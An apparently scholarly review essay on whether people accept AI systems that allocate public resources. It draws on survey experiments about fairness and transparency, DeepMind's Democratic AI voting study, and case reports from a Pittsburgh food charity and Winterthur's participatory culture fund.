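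After giving their first answers, the parents learned that the algorithm worked for pupils who had been in the district since elementary school but had no earlier grades for those who had moved around, many of them from poorer families. It wrongly rated these pupils as low need and never recommended them for a tutor. Of the parents who had thought the algorithm fairer, 37% now said the district should not use it.

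Across all parents, 63% had judged the algorithm fairer at first, and 43% wanted the district to use it after the update. The gap does not measure the effect of the news, because the two figures come from different questions and every group had heard about the fault before answering the second. The differences between groups are more informative. Among the algorithm's initial supporters, those with at most a high school education were about ten percentage points more likely to turn against it than college graduates, and those with incomes under $30,000 were about eight points more likely to do so than those with incomes above $100,000. Parents whose children were most at risk from the error were thus the least willing to overlook it. A district that relied on the average opinion of all parents would give most weight to those with less reason to worry.

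### When people expect the human to be biased

People may prefer human decision-makers partly because they hope for favourable treatment. In the first of three experiments from 2022, researchers asked 119 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a human resources manager would assess them and one where an AI would. On average, participants thought the AI would be more impartial, but 77% preferred the manager. Participants also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager, and one pointed out that a machine would take no account of charm.

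In the second experiment, the researchers told 369 people that the human was biased, and varied the direction of the bias. The decisions concerned hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. The share of participants who chose the human over the AI was 63% when the bias favoured them, 19% when it worked against them, and 37% when they did not know its direction. Most people therefore chose the AI unless they knew the bias favoured them.

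But participants also read that the AI would ignore characteristics such as race, gender and class, and judge applicants on their qualifications alone. No real applicant can be so certain that the human is biased and the AI is not. In the third experiment, the bias was less explicit. Participants imagined that people in their industry either respected them or looked down on them, then chose who should interview them for a new job. Of those who imagined being respected, 19% chose the AI, compared with 41% of those who imagined being looked down on. Most of the second group still preferred the manager.

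*Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to patients competing for treatment. Participants thought computer programs were less biased and made fewer errors than staff, and that staff had more agency and feeling. The paper describes autonomous technology as "a compelling alternative to humans" for this task.

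These findings are more consistent with Johnson and Zhang's than they appear. People in the 2022 experiments became more favourable to the machine after hearing about a flaw in the human, while people in the school survey became less favourable to the machine after hearing about a flaw in it. Each study disclosed only one side's faults, as Johnson and Zhang acknowledge about their own. A council considering an AI allocator would have to tell residents about the errors of both the software and the officials it would replace, and none of these experiments shows what residents would choose after hearing about both.

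### Decisions about real money

Respondents in most of these surveys had nothing at stake. In Chugunova and Luhan's online experiment, *Ruled by robots* (2024), by contrast, participants earned money for completing tasks, and either a person or an algorithm could then redistribute the earnings. Over 60% chose the algorithm (64%, according to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*). Unlike in the 2022 experiments, the choice did not seem to depend on fear that a human would discriminate.

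Afterwards, however, the participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they got and on their own ideas of fairness. In *Ruled by robots*, the University of Portsmouth's statement about the research, Luhan explains that people could tolerate a reasonable departure from their ideals but reacted very badly to a redistribution that fitted no established principle of fairness. An allocator that people generally accept can therefore still lose support by making one decision that nobody can justify.

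The experiment also shows that people's apparent attitude toward algorithms depends on when researchers ask. The same participants seemed to like algorithms when choosing a decision-maker but dislike them when giving ratings, so recording only one of these measures would have been misleading. Someone may choose an algorithm as protection against a stranger, then judge its decision by how much it pays them.

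Workers' behaviour in a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse gives some further support for machine allocation. Some workers got their lists of items to collect from a computer terminal and others from a manager. Those who used the terminal thought their lists were fairer and worked almost 20% more efficiently. However, assigning these lists is a very routine kind of allocation, and people are usually most comfortable with algorithms in routine tasks.

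*We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people gave up some of their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as they did to punish unfair humans. An authority should therefore not count on an AI to reduce the anger of people who get nothing.

### Losing a budget vote to an AI

The experiment closest to participatory budgeting formed part of the same Spanish survey in which people ranked AI last. Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo describe it in *Either I win or nobody wins*. In July 2023, respondents imagined that their regional government had invited them to take part in a participatory budget. They saw a list of proposals and chose up to three, within a limit of €23 million. The researchers had randomly assigned each of them to one of four procedures:

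- a majority vote;
- a majority vote in which respondents also saw arguments;
- a transparent AI, which used everyone's votes to select the best outcome;
- an opaque AI, which selected the best outcome without showing how.

Half the respondents under each procedure then saw a result that matched their own choices, and half saw one that did not. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with both the process and the outcome.

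Whether the result matched people's choices mattered far more than who or what produced it. The procedure made a difference mainly among those who lost. They were most satisfied when the opaque AI decided, and significantly less satisfied under both kinds of vote and under the transparent AI.

This could mean that losers would rather not know how an AI reached its decision, but the two AI procedures differed in more than openness. The transparent AI worked from the participants' votes, so its losers could infer that other people had wanted something else, just as they could after a majority vote. Losers under the opaque AI learned only that it had judged another set of proposals best. The paper's title hints at another explanation, that people who cannot win may prefer an outcome in which no other voter has beaten them.

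Two more groups would have separated these explanations. One could have had an AI that counts the votes but doesn't disclose its method, and the other an AI that ignores the votes and openly explains what it uses instead, such as the number of people each proposal would help. If losers were content with the second AI, their discontent elsewhere would come from the other voters and have little to do with secrecy.

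The finding that winning mattered more than procedure fits the view of Esaiasson and colleagues that outcome favourability matters most, but outcomes can also matter to people who gain nothing from them. Researchers in Germany asked 1,602 people about a scheme for allocating COVID-19 vaccines, and varied whether humans or an automated system made the decision and whether teachers or prisoners came first. Respondents' views on which group deserved priority affected how legitimate they found the allocation, as did their general trust in automated decisions. Most respondents presumably had no personal stake in either group's place in the queue, so "outcome favourability" would be too narrow a term for what drove their judgements here.

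### Three amounts of explanation

Whereas the Spanish experiment changed both the AI's method and its openness, *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) changed only the explanation. In this study, 929 people in Germany tested what they were told was an AI that divided places among a group. Each went through four scenarios, on work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences, waited while other group members appeared to join, and then learned whether they had got what they asked for. In reality there was no group and no AI, and each participant won two of the four scenarios, chosen at random.

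Between entering their preferences and receiving the result, participants saw one of three screens.

| Transparency | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Low | An empty placeholder screen |
| Balanced | A short list of the factors the AI had considered |
| High | A description of the optimisation algorithm, a diagram of a neural network, and a table of the group's preferences |

Esch and colleagues expected the short list to work best because they thought that no explanation would leave people suspicious and a long one would overwhelm them. They measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely under a model that includes an effect as under one that leaves it out, and a factor below 1 means that the data are more likely under the model that leaves it out. The factor was about 10¹⁵³ for the effect of winning on the perceived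 fairness of the procedure. It was at most about 0.003 for the effect of transparency on each of the five measures: procedural fairness, fairness of the outcome, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system. The explanations also did not help people who lost.

Some of this may be due to the explanations themselves. In the workplace scenario, participants had just told the system which task they wanted, what experience they had and how they liked to work. They then read on the balanced screen that the AI had weighed these three things against the available places, most of which they could have guessed from the questions. Even the long explanation described how the system worked in general, not why a particular person had failed to get a garden plot.

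The design also drew attention to winning, because every participant won twice and lost twice and could compare the two, but saw only one level of transparency. A Bayes factor also depends on the range of effect sizes assumed plausible in advance. Esch and colleagues kept their software's default settings, which assume a very broad range for effects of this kind and can make a small effect look like none. The result is strong evidence that these explanations made no large difference, and weaker evidence that they made no difference at all.

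People's views of the task mattered more. Participants rated each task on a scale from entirely human to entirely mechanical, and those who thought a task more mechanical judged the AI fairer, trusted it more and accepted its decisions more readily. The researchers did not control these views. The average rating was near the midpoint in all four scenarios, so ratings varied mostly between people rather than between scenarios, and people who already liked AI may have been more inclined to see a task as mechanical.

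Among participants who lost, the link between seeing a task as mechanical and judging the outcome fair was strongest for those who got the long technical explanation. This suggests that the same explanation can affect people in opposite ways. A diagram of a neural network may reassure someone who thinks of sharing out garden plots as a calculation, and put off someone who thinks it calls for human judgement. The two reactions would partly cancel out in an average over everyone. But the same pattern did not appear for trust, acceptance or the fairness of the procedure, so it may not hold up in another sample.

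### Letting people change the result

An earlier laboratory study, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), separated some meanings of "transparency". Groups divided goods with the help of an algorithm. The researchers first explained the standard of fairness that the algorithm applied, then showed everyone's stated preferences beside what each person had received. Lastly, they let the group discuss the division and change it.

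Explaining the standard did not make the division seem fairer on its own. Showing preferences and results had mixed effects because it assured some people that they had done well and showed others that they had not. Being able to change the division consistently made it seem fairer. Some groups found that no other division would please everyone, and others made exchanges that suited their circumstances better than the algorithm's solution.

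This gave people what Thibaut and Walker, writing about legal disputes, called decision control, whereas an explanation gives them no control. Participants in Esch's experiment could state their preferences but could not change the result. Small groups sharing a few goods can renegotiate easily, but if a hundred thousand residents could each reopen a city budget, the process would never end. If patients could bargain over a donated liver, the most persuasive might get it. At that scale, the nearest equivalents may be a right to challenge errors and a vote on the rule itself.

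### Why unpopular systems seem opaque

Explanations had little effect in the experiments, but surveys regularly link transparency with approval. In those that Lünich and Starke reviewed, people's views of AI in democratic decisions depended partly on how transparent they thought it was. Both findings can be right, because the surveys measured how transparent a system seemed to people, while the experiments changed how much people actually learned.

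Suppose an AI allocates 50 places among 100 applicants. Of the winners, 20% call the system opaque and 20% disapprove of it. Of the losers, 80% do each. Within each group, whether a person calls the system opaque is unrelated to whether they disapprove of it.

| | Call it opaque | Of whom disapprove | Call it clear | Of whom disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 winners | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| 50 losers | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
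| All 100 | 50 | 34 | 50 | 16 |

Among those who find the system opaque, 68% disapprove, compared with 32% of those who find it clear. The gap arises because losing makes people more likely both to find the system opaque and to disapprove. If a survey did not record who had won, a consultant might see the strong association and advise the authority to publish the code, even though this would not give anyone a place.

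Conversely, someone who already dislikes the idea of being ranked by a computer may call it a black box because that criticism is familiar, and documentation would not answer her real objection. Sunstein and Gaffe, in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, trace people's reluctance to rely on algorithms to several causes, including a wish to keep control, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by machine, a belief that human experts know things an algorithm cannot, and a lack of knowledge about algorithms. Of the causes they list, an explanation directly addresses only the lack of knowledge.

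Accurate information can even make people less willing to accept an AI's allocation. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) found that people expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and that they object to this when the trade-offs are moral ones. A plain explanation of how an organ allocation system maximises total years of life would confirm what they feared. Patients should still be given that explanation, because they can only argue against a rule they know about. Someone also has to be able to see that a school's algorithm has never recommended a child who changed districts.

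In the two cases where information raised support, people learned something in the method's favour. Kaiser and colleagues told respondents that the algorithm had good data. Students in Zurich learned that Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which many of them evidently considered a good principle. Esch's participants, by contrast, learned that the AI had considered their answers, which they had probably taken for granted. Before a council pays for explanations of its allocator, it should ask what residents wrongly believe about the system, or what they would approve of if they knew about it.

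### Satisfied losers and legitimate decisions

The Spanish survey gives the clearest reason not to treat satisfaction as legitimacy. Respondents ranked AI last when asked how public decisions should be made in general. Yet among those who lost out in the hypothetical budget decision, people who lost to an opaque AI were more satisfied than people who lost a vote. Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo measured satisfaction with the process and with its outcome. A person can be fairly satisfied with both and still think a government should not let an undisclosed algorithm divide €23 million.

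Losing a vote is disappointing partly because you learn what your fellow citizens want. Knowing this also gives you a reason to accept the result, since voters in a democracy should give some weight to each other's wishes. An opaque AI doesn't show people what others want, so it removes both this source of disappointment and this reason to accept the result. The losers also can't check its decision, so even if nobody complains, it fails Leventhal's requirement that people be able to correct mistakes.

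Observers can also be too forgiving. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people were less outraged when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They became even more forgiving after an explanation of how the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data. The explanation made the system more acceptable to observers without reducing the discrimination, so a rise in approval after a disclosure does not show that a system deserves approval.

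These observers also reacted more mildly than the participants who paid to punish unfair algorithms. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that the loan decisions affected somebody else. Most respondents in surveys about AI allocators are also observers, including the parents who read about pupils in an imaginary school district. Their answers may show what the public would tolerate, which matters to politicians, but cannot replace the views of people who are denied the resource.

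Schmidt understands perceived legitimacy as involving voluntary compliance by people whose interests a decision has harmed. Esch and colleagues came closest to measuring this by asking losers about acceptance separately from fairness and trust, but their participants knew the allocation was hypothetical and had nothing to comply with. A more demanding test would let an AI divide something people need and then record whether the losers appeal, whether they leave the scheme, and whether they would keep the same allocator for the next round, knowing they might lose again.

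## Experiments in which people voted for an AI-designed rule

Participants in most of the survey experiments did not have to live with the allocator they chose, but those in an experiment by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did for a few minutes. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment and the method, which the researchers call Democratic AI. They trained an AI to design a rule for sharing the proceeds of a group investment. New players then tried that rule and a rival for real money, and voted on which to keep.

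### The investment game

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One of them, picked at random, always gets ten. The other three get two, four, six, eight or ten each, depending on the version of the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and an allocation rule divides it among the four.

The experiments compared the AI's rule with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player in proportion to the share of her own coins that she contributed, on the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for what they started with.

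Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The richer player contributes five and the others contribute everything, so the fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed. Those shares are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5. The richer player therefore gets 17.6 × 0.5/3.5, or about 2.5, and each of the others gets 17.6/3.5, or about 5.0. The totals in the table include the coins the richer player kept.

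| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player | Richer player's total if she gives five | Her total if she gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

Only the libertarian rule rewards the richer player for contributing. If she stops, the fund shrinks to 9.6 coins, and each poorer player's payout under the liberal egalitarian rule drops from 5.0 to 3.2, the same amount the libertarian rule pays them. The rule that pays poorer players the most therefore depends on the richer player contributing against her own interest.

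When 756 people played under these rules, their behavior largely matched the predictions in the table. Contributions declined over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule, and the richer player's contributions rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat. To win votes, a designer has to offer the three poorer players favorable terms without discouraging the richer player, who supplies most of the money, from contributing.

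### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues built their rule in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game under a variety of rules, which gave them roughly 4,000 sets of pilot data.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people. Each "virtual player" sees what everyone contributed and received, keeps a memory of earlier rounds, and predicts how many coins a person in the same position would contribute next.
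3. They trained another network to divide the fund among the virtual players. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error to raise a score. The score was the number of votes it could expect from the virtual players against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among human-designed rules.
4. They froze the resulting rule and tested it on new people. The new data improved the virtual players, and the cycle could start again.

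The simulation was necessary because training took about 20 million votes, far more than any researcher could collect from people. The virtual players voted according to a formula. The probability that a player votes for rule A over rule B is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · (R_A − R_B)))

where R_A is the sum of the player's payouts under rule A, each divided by her endowment, and R_B is the same sum under rule B. The researchers chose this measure because it had best predicted people's votes in the pilots.

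The formula affected what the AI learned. An extra coin adds 0.5 to the sum for a player who starts with two coins, but only 0.1 for a player who starts with ten. It therefore takes fewer coins to win a poorer player's vote, and there are three poorer players. The formula also has no term for fairness or clarity, so the AI could win simulated votes only through payouts. In the later elections with real people, payouts relative to endowment helped predict votes whichever rival rule the AI's rule faced. But when the rival was the libertarian or liberal egalitarian rule, the number of coins received was the stronger predictor.

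The resulting rule follows the liberal egalitarian idea of rewarding players for the share of their coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. If everyone has ten coins and one player contributes four, the libertarian rule would return 6.4 coins to her. The AI's rule would give her almost nothing and divide her share among the others.

Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the network no memory, so its payouts depend only on the current round. They could therefore plot the whole rule as a surface and describe it in a sentence or two, which is rare for a rule learned by a neural network.

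### The election results

Each group first played ten rounds with the fund split equally. Its members then played ten rounds under each of two rules, in varying order, and voted between them. The AI's rule won overall against every rule it was compared with.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2% |
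| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

The AI-designed rule's win over the liberal egalitarian rule is its least secure. Koster and colleagues divide 951 votes by 1,744 in the paper, but their breakdown of where the votes came from, in the preprint's supplement, adds up to 1,768 voters, which makes the share 53.8%.

| Endowments | Votes for the AI's rule over the liberal egalitarian rule |
|---|---|
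| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64.5% |

When everyone has ten coins, giving a larger share of one's coins is the same as giving more coins, so the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules pay out identically. The AI's biggest win over the liberal egalitarian rule came in this equal version, so it was also a win over the libertarian rule. Across the four unequal versions, the AI's rule got 50.9% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, effectively a tie.

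The paper combines the two most unequal versions into a single vote share of 47.4% for the AI's rule and reports no reliable difference between the rules. But its test was one-sided, so it could detect only whether the AI's rule was more popular, not whether it was less popular. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, where redistribution matters most, the AI's rule probably lost. The virtual players had predicted that it would win narrowly in that version, with 51.3%.

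One contest was against a rule trained on "rational" players, which were simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. This favoured three of the four voters, but real richer players soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and the rule lost the vote. With equal endowments, the two AI rules were about equally popular, so the data on human behaviour mainly helped when players started out unequal.

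The human referees were 61 former players. They trained for up to an hour, mostly by dividing funds among virtual players, and earned £2 for each vote they won. They punished richer players less than the AI's rule did, and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. The AI's rule won 62.4% of the vote according to the published paper, and 63.3% according to the preprint. However, the AI was trained on millions of simulated votes, while the referees practised on three full games and a short refresher. The result shows that the AI could outdo briefly trained amateurs, but a panel of economists with a month to study the game would have been harder to beat.

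### Voting for "referee A" or "referee B"

The players did not know that an AI had designed one of the rules. The screens that Koster and colleagues reproduce label the rules "referee A" and "referee B" and distinguish them only by a colour and a symbol. In the contest with human referees, the researchers also delayed the AI's payouts to match human decision times. They acknowledge in the published paper that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known which referee was human.

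Concealing the designer lets people judge a rule by how it treats them, without being swayed by a general liking or dislike of AI. The Zurich students similarly judged two budgets without knowing which voting rule had produced them. But the players also never agreed to let an AI write their rules. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 65.8% of respondents said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people. Someone with that view could still vote for referee B because the designer was concealed.

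How much it matters that an AI designed a rule depends on whether the AI keeps making decisions. If it does, people may reasonably want to know that they are dealing with a machine. But if the result is a fixed rule that fits in two sentences, a council could publish, debate and adopt it like any other formula. Its origin would then matter about as much as the origin of a tax rate that a consultant suggested.

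The players did not know how either rule worked and had to infer it from ten rounds of payouts. Unlike survey respondents, they had experienced how the rules affected them and changed other people's behaviour. But they could not say what they were voting for. A player could like referee B without realising that it would pay her almost nothing if she ever gave less than half.

After voting, players answered seven questions by choosing referee A or B. They were asked which would be fairer, more transparent or predictable, better at encouraging collaboration, and more lenient, and which would lead to everyone, the majority or the player herself doing better. Every answer except the one on leniency predicted the vote. The answer about the player's own earnings was by far the best predictor. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested, which is further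 evidence of how much outcome favourability matters.

Oddly, players rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, even though the egalitarian rule simply split the fund equally and no rule could be easier to predict. Players may have meant that they could predict what others would contribute, but it seems more likely that they had already decided which rule they liked and rated it highly on everything they were asked about. If so, their answers on fairness are also weak evidence that they saw the AI's rule as fair in its own right.

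### When the AI maximises earnings instead of votes

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings rather than votes. In this game, an allocator hands out a shared pool of up to 200 units to four players. The players keep as much as they like and return the rest, which grows by 40%. If they keep too much, the pool runs out and the game is effectively over.

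Simple rules did badly over 40 rounds. When the allocator gave everyone an equal amount, players kept too much, and only 5% of groups still had a pool at the end. When it gave out units in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of groups still had a pool. But anyone who returned nothing once got nothing from then on, and no group finished with all four players still receiving units.

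The AI's allocations produced about 150% more earnings than the proportional rule, the better of these two, and less inequality. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone earns the same towards 1 when one person earns everything, was just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 under the proportional rule. The AI typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

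This AI did have a memory, and its behaviour was hard to explain. The researchers therefore wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. The rule divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

w = (R/200)²²

where R is the size of the pool. A full pool is shared equally. At 190 units the equal part is about 32%, at 180 about 10%, and at 150 almost nothing. The formula rewards those who rebuild the pool and lets everyone back in once it has recovered.

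In a direct comparison with 80 groups for each method, a retrained version of the AI earned players more in total than the simple formula, but distributed the earnings less equally. Players rated the formula fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

However, the two groups of players received different explanations. Those under the formula read how it would respond to a full or a nearly empty field of flowers, which represented the pool. Those under the AI read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a text that Koster and colleagues describe as "intentionally less informative". Each group played under only one of the two and rated it, so nobody chose between them. Players may have rated the formula higher because they could follow it, because it was more equal, or because someone had explained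 it to them. A further group that played under the formula but read only its goal would have helped separate these reasons.

Other researchers have used AI to increase cooperation without asking people to vote on it. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, let an AI recommend which players in a network should make or break connections. By the end, groups with the AI cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in networks that never changed. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the common-pool problem to networks of overlapping pools and converts the AI's policy into readable rules, but tests them only in simulation. It notes that researchers often judge learned policies mainly by performance. People can still object to how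 an allocator achieves high cooperation and high earnings.

A target that seems sensible can also lead to rules that few people would vote for. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes the AI Economist, which set taxes for simulated workers to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It imposed rates of more than 50% on every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. The review calls this regressive and unlikely to be politically acceptable.

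### What winning a vote can justify

A vote among people who have tried both options, with money at stake, is better evidence of perceived legitimacy than a survey answer about an imaginary city. But it is evidence only that more people preferred one rule to the other. The players could not propose a rule, choose the rival rules, change how many coins each person started with, or give the AI a goal other than winning votes. Residents in South Dublin did supply the ideas, though the council chose the voting rule.

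Whoever chooses the options in a vote has power over the result, because a rule can win by facing weak opponents. Koster and colleagues present this power as a safeguard, since humans keep some control by choosing the AI's competitors, but those humans were the researchers. A later method, HCMD-zero, partly corrects this. It starts with a rule that divides the fund at random, has people vote between two trials of it, trains a new rule on imitations of those people, and repeats. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven rounds it produced a rule that was more popular than strong human-designed ones. The researchers didn't have to supply any rivals, though they still chose the game and what counted as success.

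The study also provides little evidence about how people respond to losing a vote. Between a third and a half of players voted against the AI's rule, and Koster and colleagues did not ask them whether they accepted it. To give players a reason to vote honestly, the researchers chose the rule for the final four rounds by lottery, with each vote adding a quarter to a rule's chance of being chosen. A group that voted three to one for the AI's rule could therefore still end up playing under its rival. This is a clever way to learn what people prefer, but it cannot show whether a minority would go along with a majority's choice.

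A more basic objection is that training an AI to win majority votes gives it an incentive to sacrifice the minority. Koster and colleagues raise this "tyranny of the majority" but argue that it is less acute in their game, because the minority is the player with the most coins, just as the rich are a minority in most societies. They add that designers could change how the AI is scored to protect smaller groups, as constitutions do.

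The first reply has limited force, as the defeat of the rule trained on "rational" players shows. That rule sacrificed the minority, the one richer player, and it failed because she could stop contributing. She held 10 of the group's 16 coins and the others held 2 each, so everyone suffered when she withdrew. Patients with a rare disease, or the residents of a small district, have nothing comparable to withhold. If an AI took money from them to please everyone else, the majority would be better off and the AI's score would rise.

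Changing the score could prevent this, but somebody would have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly. The votes cannot settle that, since the protection is meant to limit what votes can do. Koster and colleagues say their method allows such limits but do not argue for or against them.

Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, have since been more critical of it. They write that training AI on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They also warn that people may change their behaviour to influence a rule if they know it will be trained on that behaviour. Crowdworkers playing for half an hour had little reason to do this, but a residents' association would have a strong reason if it knew that next year's housing rule would depend on this year's responses.

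Koster and colleagues reject "AI government", in which an AI makes policy without human intervention. They see their method as a way to develop proposals that elected representatives can then decide whether to adopt, and their results can support no more than that. On this view, the players' votes are evidence that a rule may prove popular, but its authority comes from a council's decision to adopt it. The council would also have to defend the rule in public, including the part that pays almost nothing to people who give less than half. Residents might well ask what happens to someone who gave less because she had rent to pay, a question that never came up among players who received fresh coins every round.

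## Case reports of allocation algorithms in use

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to pantries, shelters and other non-profits. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project with the charity to build an algorithm that decides who gets each donation. Some of the people affected by these decisions helped to write the rule, unlike the players in DeepMind's experiment.

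On a busy day, each of the charity's dispatchers had to place more than 100 donations. They tended to think first of organisations they had used recently, and 20% of recipients received 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more evenly could mean longer drives, because many donors are in wealthier areas.

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers accepted three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers (one of them a couple) and six donors. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who reported their education had a degree. Only the staff of recipient organisations represented the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them.

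### Models that vote

The researchers turned each person's judgements into a model in four steps:

1. The participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The descriptions gave travel time, number of clients, local poverty, income and access to food, and recent donations.
2. A program estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participant i's model scores an organisation as μᵢ(x) = βᵢᵀx, which means multiplying each factor in x by its weight in βᵢ and adding up the results.
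3. The participant could also write a scoring rule by hand.
4. The researchers tested both versions on 50 new choices, and the participant picked the one that represented her better.

For the 14 people with full results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the new choices, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. Ten of the 15 people who finished the process picked the learned model. One pantry director picked his handwritten rule because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though the rule matched only 76% of his choices and the learned model matched 90%. A member of the charity's staff wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but when choosing between pairs she put more weight on travel time. She picked the learned model because she found it more realistic. The two methods drew out different priorities, so the researchers' choice of method affected how her model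 would vote.

For every donation, each model ranks all eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m organisations, the one in place k gets m − k points. If one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then A gets two points in total, B three and C one. Computer scientists call this approach virtual democracy, because people express their judgements once and their models vote on every later case. Eight participants left before the step for checking their models, but *WeBuildAI* counts all 23 models in the final vote.

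Votes were weighted by role. All but one of the participants who discussed the matter wanted this, and on average they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to drivers and 11% to donors. Dividing these shares within each group gives each staff member about 15 votes in 100 and each recipient's representative three. Participants reasoned that staff should have the most influence because they know the whole operation. But the staff also cared more than the other groups about travel time, so the weighting affects who gets food.

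The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, their Borda scores, how each group ranked them and the factors on which each stands out, then makes the final choice. Participants liked having a person in charge. The screen explains the recommendations to the dispatcher, but a pantry that gets nothing does not see the explanation.

### What changed in Pittsburgh

The evidence on fairness comes from interviews, without before-and-after ratings. All participants said the charity's openness and the range of people involved made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. One driver still called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less, because she had seen how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

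To estimate the effect on deliveries, the researchers reran 1,760 donations from 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations (0 is equal) | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share going to the less-served half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm did better on every measure, including distance, which the charity had feared would get worse. The researchers had not yet put the system into use. They compared it with the dispatchers and with random allocation, but not with a simple formula for need and distance that one employee could have written. Such a formula might have done as well, so the gains do not show that participation improved the deliveries.

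### Residents who set the weights

Winterthur's culture fund used its algorithm to spend real money, with weights that came from residents. For the 2025 round, a foundation invited 250 people drawn by lot from the city's register. Forty-two accepted and four later dropped out. *Komitee Equal Shares* acknowledges that the 38 who remained were not a cross-section of the city, since over 60% had a tertiary education. Each received 500 francs for several days' work.

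The committee first agreed on eight aims, which the foundation published in its call for projects. Members then weighted the aims by distributing points. Curiosity and learning got 19%, support for newcomers 11%, and tradition and history 6%. Members also voted on how to divide the budget between group judgements about these aims and individual votes. The share they proposed for group judgements ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged just under 50%, so the committee split the money equally between the two.

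The algorithm, an adaptation of the Method of Equal Shares, treats each aim as an extra voter with its own account. Of the 380,000 francs available, the account for curiosity and learning held about 36,000 and the one for tradition about 11,000, while each of the 36 members who attended the final workshop had about 5,300. Small groups discussed the projects under each aim and gave them points, and members then voted individually. A puppet theatre that asked for 14,893 francs to tour the city by bicycle won with combined support from members and aims, though neither would have been enough alone. Receipts showed where each member's and each aim's money had gone.

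With these changes, the proofs about proportionality no longer apply, because the published procedure funds the affordable project with the most support rather than the one with the lowest price per unit of utility. The paper calls it "open to debate" whether the result is strictly proportional.

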